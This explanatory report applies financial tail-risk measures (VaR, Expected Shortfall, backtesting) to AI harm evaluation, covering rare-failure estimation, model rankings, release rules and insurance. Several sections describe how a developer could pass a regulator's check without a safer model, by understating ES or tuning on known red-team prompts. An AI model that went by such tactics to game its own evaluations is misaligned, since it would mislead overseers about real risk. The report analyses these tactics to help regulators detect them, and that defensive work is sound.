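In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report a larger saving on one small model by extrapolating from less safe variants to the original. Their method outperformed importance sampling at identifying which prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000. That is useful for a red team, but it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate enough to calculate ES.

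### Nested severity thresholds

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, which estimates the probability of severe behavior using only a model's responses. It generates prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, so the distribution of prompts is known exactly. After 1,000 runs, it keeps the 100 most severe and sets a threshold at the mildest of them. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, accepts only new prompts whose responses stay above the threshold, and repeats the process. Each completed step divides the probability by ten. If three steps are complete and 41% of the current runs reach the target severity, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.41 = 0.00041.

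Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 200 evaluations mentioned in the abstract were enough only when at least 10% of prompts caused the behaviour, and ordinary sampling can handle such cases. Rarer behaviours took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. That is still efficient, since 3,700 ordinary runs would contain only one or two cases of an event with probability 0.00041. In the four comparisons with direct sampling, the average RareTrap estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals, but Eshra and colleagues did not validate estimates of much lower probabilities.

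Eshra and colleagues measure severity by the length or repetitiveness of a response, which matters for computing costs but is not harm in the usual sense. Their prompts are mostly nonsense, and replacing the small model that converts random numbers into prompts changed one estimate for Qwen3.8-27B from 5% to 0.09%. They therefore present their results as controlled measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence", so the results describe the tail of a fixed test population.

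Red-team rubrics would also be too coarse for this method, which needs a severity scale that separates the worst tenth of runs from the rest. If 96% of runs score 0, as they do for model B, the first threshold is 0 and every run passes it. Eshra and colleagues note that ties can bias their estimates even on the scales they used.

### From exceedance probabilities to ES

All of these methods estimate an exceedance probability or something close to it. One such probability can show whether VaR is above a threshold: if P(S > s) is greater than 1−p, VaR at level p is above s. ES needs the probability at every threshold from VaR upwards, because

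$$\mathrm{ES}_p=\mathrm{VaR}_p+\frac{1}{1-p}\int_{\mathrm{VaR}_p}^{\infty}P(S>s)\,ds.$$

On a scale with a few grades, the integral is a short sum. Model B has 4% of runs above 0 and 1% above 10, so its ES at 95% is again (10 × 0.04 + 90 × 0.01) / 0.05 = 26.

RareTrap's intermediate thresholds supply some of these probabilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, 10% of responses reached 878 tokens, 1% reached 1,719, 0.1% reached 8,118 and 0.0335% reached 20,000. The 1% threshold, 1,719 tokens, is the estimate of VaR at 99%. Between two thresholds, the exceedance probability must lie between the probabilities at those thresholds. If responses over 20,000 tokens count as 20,000, ES at 99% is therefore between about 2,800 and 9,300 tokens. The same run gives a single estimate of VaR but a threefold range for ES. Scores from the runs between the thresholds could narrow that range,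 but they would not show how long responses would become without the limit.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that each query crosses one harm threshold, so an analyst would first have to repeat the calculation for each severity grade. The analyst could reuse the same weighted answers for every grade, but a less safe model tuned to produce moderately harmful answers may rarely produce the worst ones. The analyst would then average the probabilities across queries, weighting each by its query's share of the reference distribution. StrongREJECT provides neither those shares nor a severity for each kind of harm, so the analyst would need to find both elsewhere.

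## Checking a reported tail figure, and the incentive to understate it

A reported VaR or ES is a prediction about future runs. A regulator can check it by drawing fresh inputs from the same reference distribution, running the model and comparing the results with the reported figure. Banks call this backtesting. It is simple for VaR and harder for ES. A developer who knows which check to expect can sometimes pass it without making the model safer.

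### Counting exceedances

If exactly 1% of runs score above a developer's reported 99% VaR, a regulator who makes 250 new runs should expect 2.5 of them, on average, to score above it. If the runs are independent, the number that do has a binomial distribution, whatever the shape of the tail.

Bank supervisors apply this test to 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* divides the results into a green zone (up to 4 exceedances), an amber zone (5 to 9) and a red zone (10 or more). The table shows the chance of each result, taken from the Committee's binomial probabilities.

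| True share of runs above the reported VaR | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct report) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If the true share of runs that exceed a reported VaR is twice the permitted share, the report still has a 44% chance of a green result. Moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. If supervisors rejected a report only at seven exceedances, they would wrongly reject 1.4% of correct reports instead of 10.8%, but they would accept 37.5% of reports with a true share of 3%. The Committee therefore refused to set a single cutoff and treats an amber result as a reason to ask the bank for more information.

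More runs help considerably. With 1,000 runs, the Committee's rule for other sample sizes would extend the green zone to 14 exceedances. A correct report would pass about 92% of the time, while a report would pass only about 10% of the time if the true share were 2%. Danielsson and Zhou point out that a bank supervisor would have to wait four years for that many trading days, but a regulator with access to an AI model can make 1,000 runs at any time.

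Two other Basel rules would suit AI testing. The Basel Committee counts a day as an exceedance if that day's loss or VaR is missing. If a regulator did the same for runs that crash or go ungraded, a developer would gain nothing by losing the worst transcripts. Banks must also compare VaR both with their actual results and with the results they would have had if their positions had not changed during the day. Similarly, a regulator could test the frozen version of a model that the developer measured, to check the calculation. It could also test the version now in service, to check that the figure still applies.

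The count does not depend on how far each run exceeds VaR. A developer who correctly reports model B's VaR of 10 at 99% has an 89% chance of a green result, whether the worst runs score 100 or 10,000.

### Elicitability

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a reported figure once the outcome is known. A measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the lowest expected penalty when the report equals the measure's true value. For example, the mean is elicitable because it minimises the expected squared error.

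VaR is elicitable too. For a reported VaR of v and a run with severity s, one suitable penalty is

$$L(v,s)=\begin{cases}p\,(s-v) & \text{if } s>v\\ (1-p)(v-s) & \text{if } s\le v.\end{cases}$$

Raising v by one unit lowers the penalty by p on every run above it and raises it by 1−p on every run below it. These changes balance when a share 1−p of runs score above v, which makes v the true VaR. A regulator with two estimates of the same model's VaR can therefore compare their average penalties over many fresh runs, and the better estimate will tend to have the lower average.

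No such rule exists for ES alone. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, credit this result to Weber in 2006 and Gneiting in 2011. A chatbot with two equally large groups of users shows why. In one group, 95% of runs score 0, 2.5% score 20 and 2.5% score 100. In the other, 95% score 40 and 5% score 60. ES at 95% is 60 in both groups.

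If a scoring rule for ES existed, reporting 60 would give the lowest expected penalty in each group. It would also give the lowest for all users together, because their expected penalty is the average of the two groups' expected penalties. But 60 is the wrong answer for all users together. Their true ES is 65, because a quarter of the worst 5% of all runs score 100, half score 60 and a quarter score 40.

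For this reason, *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* concluded that regulators could not backtest ES by comparing penalties. Fissler and Ziegel then proved, in a paper published in 2016, that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, give a general formula for the scoring rules that work. A simple case, for a reported VaR of v and a positive reported ES of e, is

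$$L(v,e,s)=\ln e+\frac{1}{e}\left(v+\frac{\max(s-v,0)}{1-p}\right).$$

The average of the bracketed expression is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that minimum is the true ES. The expected penalty is then ln e + ES/e, which is lowest when e equals the true ES.

| Reported VaR, model B at 95% | Reported ES | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 4.26 |
| 0 | 13 | 4.56 |
| 0 | 52 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 26 | 4.34 |
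| 10 | 28 | 4.33 |

The true pair, a VaR of 0 and an ES of 26, has the lowest expected penalty. But a developer who wrongly reports a VaR of 10 gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting an ES of 28, which is also wrong. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* therefore warns that this method can compare only joint estimates of VaR and ES.

These results mean that a regulator who wants to rank competing estimates of one model's ES by their penalties must also collect VaR. The regulator can still compare the ES of two different models, or require developers to report ES.

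### Testing ES directly

A regulator can also test whether a reported ES is correct without comparing it with another estimate. According to Fissler and colleagues, Acerbi and Székely pointed out in 2014 that elicitability is irrelevant to this kind of test, and proposed their own tests. Koike, Chen and Lin (2024), in *Forecasting and Backtesting Gradient Allocations of Expected Shortfall*, explain that such a test instead requires identifiability, meaning that some function of the report and the outcome averages zero only when the report is correct. ES has this property when the developer reports it together with VaR.

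The regulator can use the definition of ES to test the reported figures on fresh runs. For each run, it takes the amount by which the harm exceeds the reported VaR, or zero if the harm is below VaR. It averages these amounts across all the runs, divides by 1−p and adds the reported VaR. The result should be close to the reported ES.

For model B at 95%, an ES estimate from 250 fresh runs has an expected value of 26 and a standard error of about 13. About one test in twelve contains no run that scores 100, and the estimate is then typically around 6. The regulator also has to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate. For VaR, it can set the tolerance using the binomial distribution, whatever the shape of the tail. For ES, the right tolerance depends on the severity of rare runs, which the regulator may know only from the developer's report.

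Comparing penalties also takes many runs. Suppose a developer reports an ES of 13 for model B and the regulator correctly estimates 26. The regulator would need about 1,700 fresh runs for a 50% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that its estimate is better.

*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests ES indirectly by checking VaR at several levels at once, since an average of VaRs approximates ES. The approximation can miss the worst runs. Model B's VaR is 0 at 95% and 10 at 96.25%, 97.5% and 98.75%. The average is 7.5, far below the ES of 26, because all four levels are below the 99% point where severity jumps to 100.

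### Setting a standard to beat

Passing a backtest shows only that the data did not contradict a figure, not that the figure is correct. Fissler and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 simulations of 250 daily returns whose expected value changed from day to day. They compared a forecasting method that used each day's expected value with one that reported the same VaR and ES every day. The traditional tests accepted the constant forecast even though the other was more informative.

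The constant VaR at 99% is correct on average, since losses exceed it on 1% of all days. But the chance of exceeding it is only 0.05% on a day with an expected loss of zero, and about 10% on a day with an expected loss of 2 (twice the standard deviation of the daily surprise). Similarly, a single VaR for a chatbot could be correct for all users together but far too low for people asking about chemistry.

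Fissler and colleagues propose using the joint penalty to test a bank's figures against those from a standard method. A lenient regulator would accept the bank's figures unless the standard method's did significantly better. A strict regulator would put the burden of proof on the bank, accepting its figures only if they did significantly better than the standard method's.

Nolde and Ziegel argue that comparative tests would also give banks a better incentive. In a simulation, they found that ranking forecasting methods by their results on a traditional test can produce an unreasonable order. A comparative test rewards accuracy, but it requires a credible standard. For AI, the regulator would probably have to provide that standard by estimating the tail itself.

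### Lowering VaR without fixing the worst failures

A developer can also report honestly but change which failures it fixes. Suppose the developer of model B can fix either the 30 runs that score 10 or the 10 runs that score 100, but not both.

| | VaR at 99% | ES at 99% | ES at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 100 | 26 |
| After fixing the 30 mild failures | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| After fixing the 10 severe failures | 10 | 10 | 6 |

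Under a VaR limit, the developer gains only by fixing the mild failures, but under an ES limit at either level, fixing the severe failures is the better choice.

### Reporting too low a figure

Because a backtest has to tolerate sampling error, a bank may be able to report a VaR that is slightly too low. Danielsson and Zhou estimate how far a bank can understate VaR and still have the same 89% chance of a green result as a correct report. For a typical tail index of 4, they find that the bank can understate it by at least 5%, and by more when the tail is heavier.

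An exact calculation doesn't support the 5% figure. A correct VaR has an 89% chance of a green result, and any lower VaR has a smaller chance. With a tail index of 4, reporting a VaR that is 5% too low raises the share of losses that exceed it from 1% to 1.23% and reduces the chance of a green result to about 80%. Danielsson and Zhou get an answer more favourable to the bank because they use a normal approximation for the distribution of the fifth-worst of 250 losses.

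Their broader point about heavy tails still holds. A developer who reports VaR 20% too low has about a 27% chance of a green result if the tail index is 4, but about 65% if it is 2, which means a heavier tail. Severities are then more spread out, so fewer runs fall between the reported VaR and the true one. Danielsson and Zhou conclude that the test perversely encourages banks to take more tail risk, because a bank that wants to understate its risk by a given amount is then less likely to be caught.

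They consider ES harder to manipulate and give this as the one reason to prefer it, but they calculate only how far VaR could be understated. The example of model B supports their view of which failures a developer has an incentive to fix, but a false ES can be very hard to detect. The chatbot with a fault in one run in 2,000 has an ES of about 529 at 99%. If its developer knew about the fault, they could still report an ES of 30, the figure the ordinary failures alone would give. The fault would have an 88% chance of not appearing in 250 fresh runs.

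### Tuning on a known test

Danielsson and Zhou warn that if a bank already knows the data used in a test, it can tailor both its portfolio and its choice of method to get a good result. They do not discuss AI, but the same problem probably arises when a developer tunes a model on a known set of red-team prompts.

Suppose model B's 1,000 runs come from 1,000 known prompts, and the developer trains the model to refuse the ten that produced a score of 100. VaR and ES at 99% are now both 10 on those prompts. If the training does not carry over to new prompts, 1% of runs on new prompts will still score 100, and the true ES will still be 100. ES therefore offers no protection against this kind of tuning when the regulator calculates it from the known prompts.

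Fresh prompts can expose the problem, but a VaR backtest would miss it because the reported VaR of 10 is still correct and has the usual 89% chance of a green result. The reported ES is much easier to disprove. If VaR and ES are both 10, essentially no run should score above 10, yet 250 fresh runs have a 92% chance of including at least one that scores 100.

If the developer instead trained the model to refuse all 40 prompts that had caused harm, the reported VaR would be 0. About 4% of fresh runs would exceed that figure, so the chance of a green result would be only 2.7%.

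Danielsson and Zhou recommend keeping risk-takers from knowing how their employer measures their risk, but note that this cannot work for bank regulation because its rules are public. An AI regulator could publish the measure, the level and the reference distribution, but keep the test prompts secret and draw new ones after the developer has frozen the model.

### The Basel Committee's change of measure

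The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with ES for setting bank capital. The committee's second consultation paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), settled on ES at 97.5% in place of VaR at 99%. The main reason it gave was that VaR could not capture tail risk.

The Basel Committee replaced VaR at 99% with ES at 97.5% because it expected the new measure to cover a broadly similar amount of risk, usually with more stable results and often with less sensitivity to extreme outliers. Whether the results are more stable depends on the tail and the sample size. ES at 97.5% is less sensitive to outliers than ES at 99%, but more sensitive than VaR. In a sample of 250 losses, a single loss of 10,000 adds about 1,600 to ES at 97.5% and about 4,000 to ES at 99%, while a VaR estimate based on the third-worst loss hardly changes.

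The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) gives another reason for replacing VaR with ES, which is that VaR at 99% encouraged banks to hold positions that carried little risk in normal conditions and a great deal in the tail. As a further remedy, the Committee required banks to calculate ES for a period of severe market stress.

The Committee kept VaR for backtesting. Banks must test VaR at 99% for the whole bank, and at both 97.5% and 99% for each trading desk. A desk with more than 30 exceedances at 97.5% or more than 12 at 99% in a year can no longer use its own model to set capital.

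The number of exceedances for the whole bank determines a multiplier on its capital requirement. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five exceedances and 2.00 in the red zone. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest that the reported VaR is really at the 98% level, and the higher multiplier is meant to bring it back up to 99%. Going from 1.50 to 1.70 raises capital by 13%, which is about right if losses are normally distributed. If they have a power-law tail with α = 3, the increase would have to be 26%. The Basel Committee acknowledges that heavy tails may require larger increases.

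Under these rules, ES determines how much capital a bank needs, but the backtest checks only VaR. A bank could therefore pass with a correct VaR and an ES that is much too low.

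## Where the choice of measure changes a decision

Banks use ES to decide how much capital to hold. *SHARP*, the test of eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, uses ES at 95% as its main statistic. Abhishek and colleagues propose that a user screen models by choosing the highest tail risk they will tolerate and rejecting every model whose ES is above it.

### Excluding models by their ES

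Abhishek and colleagues estimated the margin of error for these averages, each over about 45 prompts, by resampling the 901 prompts 10,000 times, using the same resampled prompts for every model.

| Model | Mean | ES at 95% | 95% interval for ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
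| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

With a tolerance of 4, five models pass. If the user also requires the whole interval to lie below 4, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro pass.

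The ranking is fairly stable. Moving the level to 90% or 97.5% reverses only one of the 55 pairs of models. Two of the ranked models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the three judges, and leaving out either judge reverses three pairs.

The two models' ES can be distinguished statistically in 44 of the 55 pairs (80%). Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose means are nearly equal, are probably not one of those pairs. Their ES gap of 0.28 is smaller than two of the gaps on the list of the most ambiguous pairs, although the list omits them. Using the same prompts for both models can cancel some of the error in the difference, but it reduced that error by at most 11% for the listed pairs. If the same is true of Gemini and Claude, their gap is about one standard error.

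gpt-oss-120b has both a lower mean and a lower ES than DeepSeek Chat, so both measures favor it, although Abhishek and colleagues also present this pair as a case where the tail changes the decision. The interval for the difference in ES between the two models, −0.23 to 1.25, includes zero. In the paper's table, models whose means are within 10% of each other differ by at most 13% in ES, whereas they write in the abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail.

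The size of the differences between models also depends on a logarithmic transformation. Abhishek and colleagues first combine the judges' grades into a harm score H between 0 and 1, then convert it to −ln(1−H). Going from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds 2.3 to the risk score, and so does going from 0.99 to 0.999. The highest ES is five times the lowest on this scale, but only 1.3 times the lowest on the original scale, where ES runs from 0.772 to 0.998. The transformation can also change the ranking. Qwen3 235B has a higher ES than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the logarithmic scale (3.90 versus 3.87) but a lower one on the original scale (0.967 versus 0.971). That gap is far too small to matter, but a larger one could also reverse.

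The logarithm spreads out scores that would otherwise cluster near 1, but harm may not grow that way. Abhishek and colleagues claim only that their scores rank responses correctly, which is not enough to justify averaging the scores. VaR would rank the models identically on both scales.

*SHARP* does not compare ES with VaR, and a limited search found no study that does so on AI harm data. Chen and colleagues come closest, with a method that can control either measure for toxicity scores. They consider ES better suited to tail risk and its error easier to estimate. They estimate the error with a simple formula for ES and a bootstrap for VaR. According to *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), Nitsure and colleagues found in 2024 that ES and average win rate ranked models differently, including on toxicity benchmarks. This result is evidence against using the average,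 but it does not show that ES is better than VaR.

The four decisions below therefore rely on worked examples.

### Releasing a model when one severity is forbidden

Suppose a developer will release a model only if at most 0.1% of runs reach severity 100. The exceedance probability answers this directly.

VaR at 99.9% gives the same answer, because it is below 100 exactly when at least 99.9% of runs score below 100. VaR at any other level can miss the problem. At 99%, for example, it is 10 for both models A and B, although 1% of model B's runs reach 100.

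An ES limit is a poor substitute for a rule that at most 0.1% of runs may reach severity 100. At that share, those runs contribute 0.001 × 100 / 0.05 = 2 to ES at 95%, so an ES limit of 2 would enforce the rule. It would also reject model A, which has an ES of 10 but never scores above 10. A limit of 10 would accept model A, but also a model that reaches severity 100 in 0.5% of runs, five times the permitted share.

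Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply an exceedance rule during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task and can weaken its refusals. They take a set of harmful or sensitive prompts and measure how far the log-probability of a safe answer to each one has fallen since fine-tuning began. The rule allows a fall of more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts. They prove that limiting the average fall would not enforce this limit. If the average fall were 1, for example, the fall could still exceed 10 on almost 10% of the prompts.

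Training needs a constraint that changes smoothly, and a count of violations jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never below it. For a fall of Δ, their settings make the ramp equal to

$$\max\big(1+10(\Delta-0.1),\,0\big)=\max(10\Delta,\,0).$$

The average of the ramp must be at most 0.05, so the average fall, counting improvements as zero, must be at most 0.005. The worst 5% of prompts then have an average fall of at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. The method therefore enforces a limit on ES at 95%, which is stricter than the exceedance rule it stands in for. Among 200 prompts, the rule would allow ten falls of any size above 0.1, but under the ramp a single fall of 1 reaches the limit. In tests on three models and three tasks, with half of the fine-tuning data harmful, the method outperformed existing defences.

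*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for approving a finished system. The evaluator sets the highest acceptable failure rate before testing, and the system passes only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is no higher than that. For a rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, this takes 2,995 runs without a failure, the same number needed for a bound on VaR at 99.9%.

Where severity is only ordinal, Srivastava reports the probability of reaching a stated grade k instead of an average:

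$$P(\text{failure})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{failure})\times P(\text{grade}\ge k\mid\text{harm}).$$

If 1% of runs fail, 5% of failures get past the safeguards and 10% of the resulting harms reach grade k, the probability that a run causes a harm that severe is 0.005%. Showing directly that the rate is that low would take about 60,000 runs without such a harm. Testers can estimate each factor with far fewer runs, for example by triggering failures on purpose to see how many the safeguards stop, though each estimate adds error.

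A test with too few runs can also block a safe model. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 0.1% and the model's true rate is 0.02%. The model has a 55% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. With about 10,500 runs, the developer could allow up to five failures and still have 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The model would then pass 98% of the time.

The 7,500 extra runs reduce the chance of wrongly holding the model back by 43 percentage points. At $1 a run, they are worth buying if that mistake costs more than about $17,500. The rare-event methods of Angell et al. and Eshra et al. could make the test cheaper, but only if they suit the harm and the population of prompts being tested.

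If the developer will not tolerate the outcome, however rarely it occurs, no number of clean runs is enough. Srivastava forbids full deployment while the evidence on an absolute prohibition is unresolved. A restricted deployment must then include a safeguard outside the model that prevents the harm from reaching anyone, and serving fewer users does not count.

An exceedance rule needs a stated severity and probability, and developers have rarely published both. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' documents on how they manage catastrophic risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

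As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish these frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which also requires a framework. But a regulator cannot use an exceedance probability, VaR or ES to check a promise to avoid "severe" risk until someone specifies how severe a harm counts and how often it may occur. Stelling and colleagues recommend stating the tolerated risk as a probability and a severity of harm, as an exceedance rule does.

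### Choosing between two models

Every risk-averse person would choose model A over model B if severity 100 really is much worse than severity 10. Choosing the model with the lower ES at 95% (10 for model A, 26 for model B) also selects model A, but choosing the one with the lower VaR at 95% selects model B.

The gap of 16 in ES is 2.5 times the standard error of model B's ES, which is about 6.4 with 1,000 runs. Model A's standard error is only about 0.3. The next table shows how often each measure would rank model B as safer in fresh samples.

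| Runs per model | ES at 95% ranks B as safer | VaR at 95% ranks B as safer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 44% |
| 300 | 5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 85% |
| 5,000 | almost never | almost always |

More runs correct the mistakes of ES but make those of VaR more certain, because the true VaR favours the wrong model.

To compare the cost of a wrong choice with the cost of testing, suppose that each unit of severity is a loss of $1, that the runs represent ordinary use, and that customers will use the chosen model a million times. Model B causes an average loss of $1.30 per use and model A $0.60, so choosing B over A would cost an extra $700,000.

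Going from 100 to 300 runs per model lowers the chance of that mistake from 26% to 5%. This saves about $148,000 on average for 400 extra runs across the two models, or $370 per extra run. Going from 300 to 1,000 saves another $35,000 for 1,400 extra runs, or $25 per extra run. Both increases are worthwhile if a run costs a few dollars, but if an expert has to spend an hour on each attack, the developer should probably stop at 300.

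Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are much harder to separate. If their true gap in ES equals the observed one, a test would need about 3,800 prompts, four times as many as *SHARP* used, for the expected difference to be significant at the 5% level. Choosing the wrong model would mean a tail about 8% worse. Abhishek and colleagues suggest putting models that the data cannot separate into one tier and treating them as interchangeable unless other evidence distinguishes them. That is sensible here because price or usefulness is likely to matter more than the remaining difference in harm.

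### Choosing a mitigation

Suppose the developer keeps model B and can make only one of two improvements. One reduces moderate failures from 30 to 15 in 1,000 runs. The other caps the worst failures at severity 10, for instance by limiting how much money an agent can move without approval.

| Model B | Mean | VaR at 95% | VaR at 99% | ES at 95% | ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.3 | 0 | 10 | 26 | 100 |
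| Half as many moderate failures | 1.15 | 0 | 10 | 23 | 100 |
| Worst failures capped at 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

VaR at 95% and 99% stays the same whichever improvement the developer makes, but the estimate at 99% could still change with a new sample. In about 42% of samples from the original model, that estimate would be 100 instead of 10, so an apparent improvement after halving the moderate failures could easily be luck.

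The cap is clearly the better option by ES at 95%, which it lowers by 18, compared with 3 for the other option. It is also better by the mean, because all of model B's harm falls in its worst 5% of runs. The two measures could rank the options differently for a model that also had many trivial failures, since removing those would lower the mean without changing the worst 5% of runs.

At a million uses and $1 of harm per unit of severity, halving the moderate failures instead of applying the cap would cost $750,000. The developer needs few extra runs to avoid that mistake, but more to check that the cap works on new inputs. After 299 fresh runs with no failures of severity 100, such failures could still occur in almost 1% of uses and cause about $900,000 more harm than if they were capped. After 2,995 such runs, that figure falls to $90,000. The roughly 2,700 extra runs therefore rule out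 up to $810,000 of remaining harm, which justifies them at almost any realistic price.

Developers can also use a tail measure in the mitigation itself. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives each step of an agent's work a harm score, adds up the scores over the whole task and limits a spectral risk measure of the total. A check on single steps would miss harm that builds up over a task, since ten steps that each score 10 can be as harmful as one that scores 100.

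A spectral measure would lead to the same choice for model B. With exponential weights and λ = 25, the measure falls from 26.2 to 24.6 if the developer halves the moderate failures, and to 6.3 if the developer applies the cap instead.

### Setting reserves and insurance

A company that must pay for the harm its model causes needs to know how large its losses could be, so ES is more useful to it than VaR. But what matters to the company is its total loss over a year, and the ES of single runs can be a poor guide to that total.

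*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for pricing insurance for AI agents. The formula multiplies the severity of a failure by its probability and by the amount of use, adjusts for the system, the sector and the risk that many customers have losses at once, then divides by one minus the profit margin to give the premium. With a million uses a year at $1 per unit of severity, model B's expected loss is $1.3 million. A 20% margin would make the premium $1.6 million before any adjustment.

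The formula contains neither VaR nor ES. Trout and colleagues would estimate probability from tests that simulate normal use, and the upper limit of severity from red-teaming. This avoids treating attack runs as a sample of ordinary use. However, the worst output a red team finds is a lower bound on the worst possible output, since a longer search could find something worse. An insurer can treat it as an upper limit only for attackers who try no harder than the red team did.

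Expected loss is a poor guide to how much money to hold in reserve. If model B's failures are independent, its total annual loss has a standard deviation of only about $10,000. But a shared fault, such as a jailbreak that spreads before the developer can block it, might have a 0.8% chance of occurring each year and would add $10 million in losses if it did.

| Annual loss, $ million | Expected | VaR at 99% | ES at 99% |
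|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| With the shared fault | 1.38 | 1.33 | 9.3 |

A reserve equal to VaR would leave about $10 million unpaid in a year with the fault. VaR at 99.9% would be $11.3 million, enough to cover the loss, but it would not reflect a fault with a 0.08% chance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) explains that the international formula for credit risk sets capital at the 99.9% quantile, so banks face the same limitation.

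However, a reserve equal to ES is $8 million larger than one equal to VaR. If capital costs 5% a year, the difference costs $400,000 a year and reduces expected unpaid claims by only about $64,000 a year. A developer that considered only these two amounts would choose the smaller reserve. A regulator has a reason to require the larger one, because it makes the developer less likely to go bankrupt and leave the people it harmed without compensation.

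Insurance can make the protection cheaper. If 100 such developers bought cover from one insurer and their faults were independent, the insurer would need only about $1.7 million per developer to match ES at 99%, instead of $9.3 million. But if they all built on the same model and its fault affected them all at once, the insurer would still need $9.3 million per developer.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. When many agents share a model, part of their ES remains no matter how many agents there are. The paper's examples use illustrative parameters, so they do not show how large that part is in practice.

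Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. But they think correlated losses are currently low, or that insurers can manage them by excluding some causes from cover, partly because many developers keep a second provider as a backup. They expect this to change quickly as businesses rely more on AI. They also warn that the most severe incidents are getting worse, from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If the tail is heavy enough, each new policy can add more catastrophe exposure than premium income.

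Extra red-team runs would do little to improve the reserve, because they cannot measure how often a shared fault will occur. The 0.8% chance a year is invented, and from experience alone it would take 299 years without a fault to be 95% confident that the true chance is below 1% a year.

For such cases, Srivastava has a strict rule. An evaluator may report VaR or ES only with a defensible loss distribution, and must otherwise describe a severe but plausible scenario and ask whether the organisation could withstand it. Here the evaluator would report a possible loss of $10 million from a shared fault, without a probability. The framework requires such a scenario for every harm with severe or irreversible consequences. (Srivastava defines ES as the average loss at or above VaR, so the formula has the same problem with ties as the one in *SHARP*.)

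Srivastava acknowledges that the rule is untested, but it makes sense for setting reserves, where a made-up probability can change the amount by millions. It would be too strict for comparing two models on a fixed set of prompts, because ES then describes only those prompts, and the comparison doesn't require knowing how often they occur in use.

Reserves also cannot offset every harm, whichever measure is used to set their size. Nagaraj and Lee point out that capital can offset only financial losses that a later payment can make good. Compensation cannot undo a death or the release of a pathogen. They prove that if human review cannot stop an irreversible action in time, safeguards that detect or contain harm cannot bring its tail risk within an acceptable limit. Only prevention can, such as removing the agent's ability to take the action.

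Some losses are too large for insurers to cover, even when money could repair the damage. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes above about $50 billion, and think governments would have to provide most of the cover above that amount.
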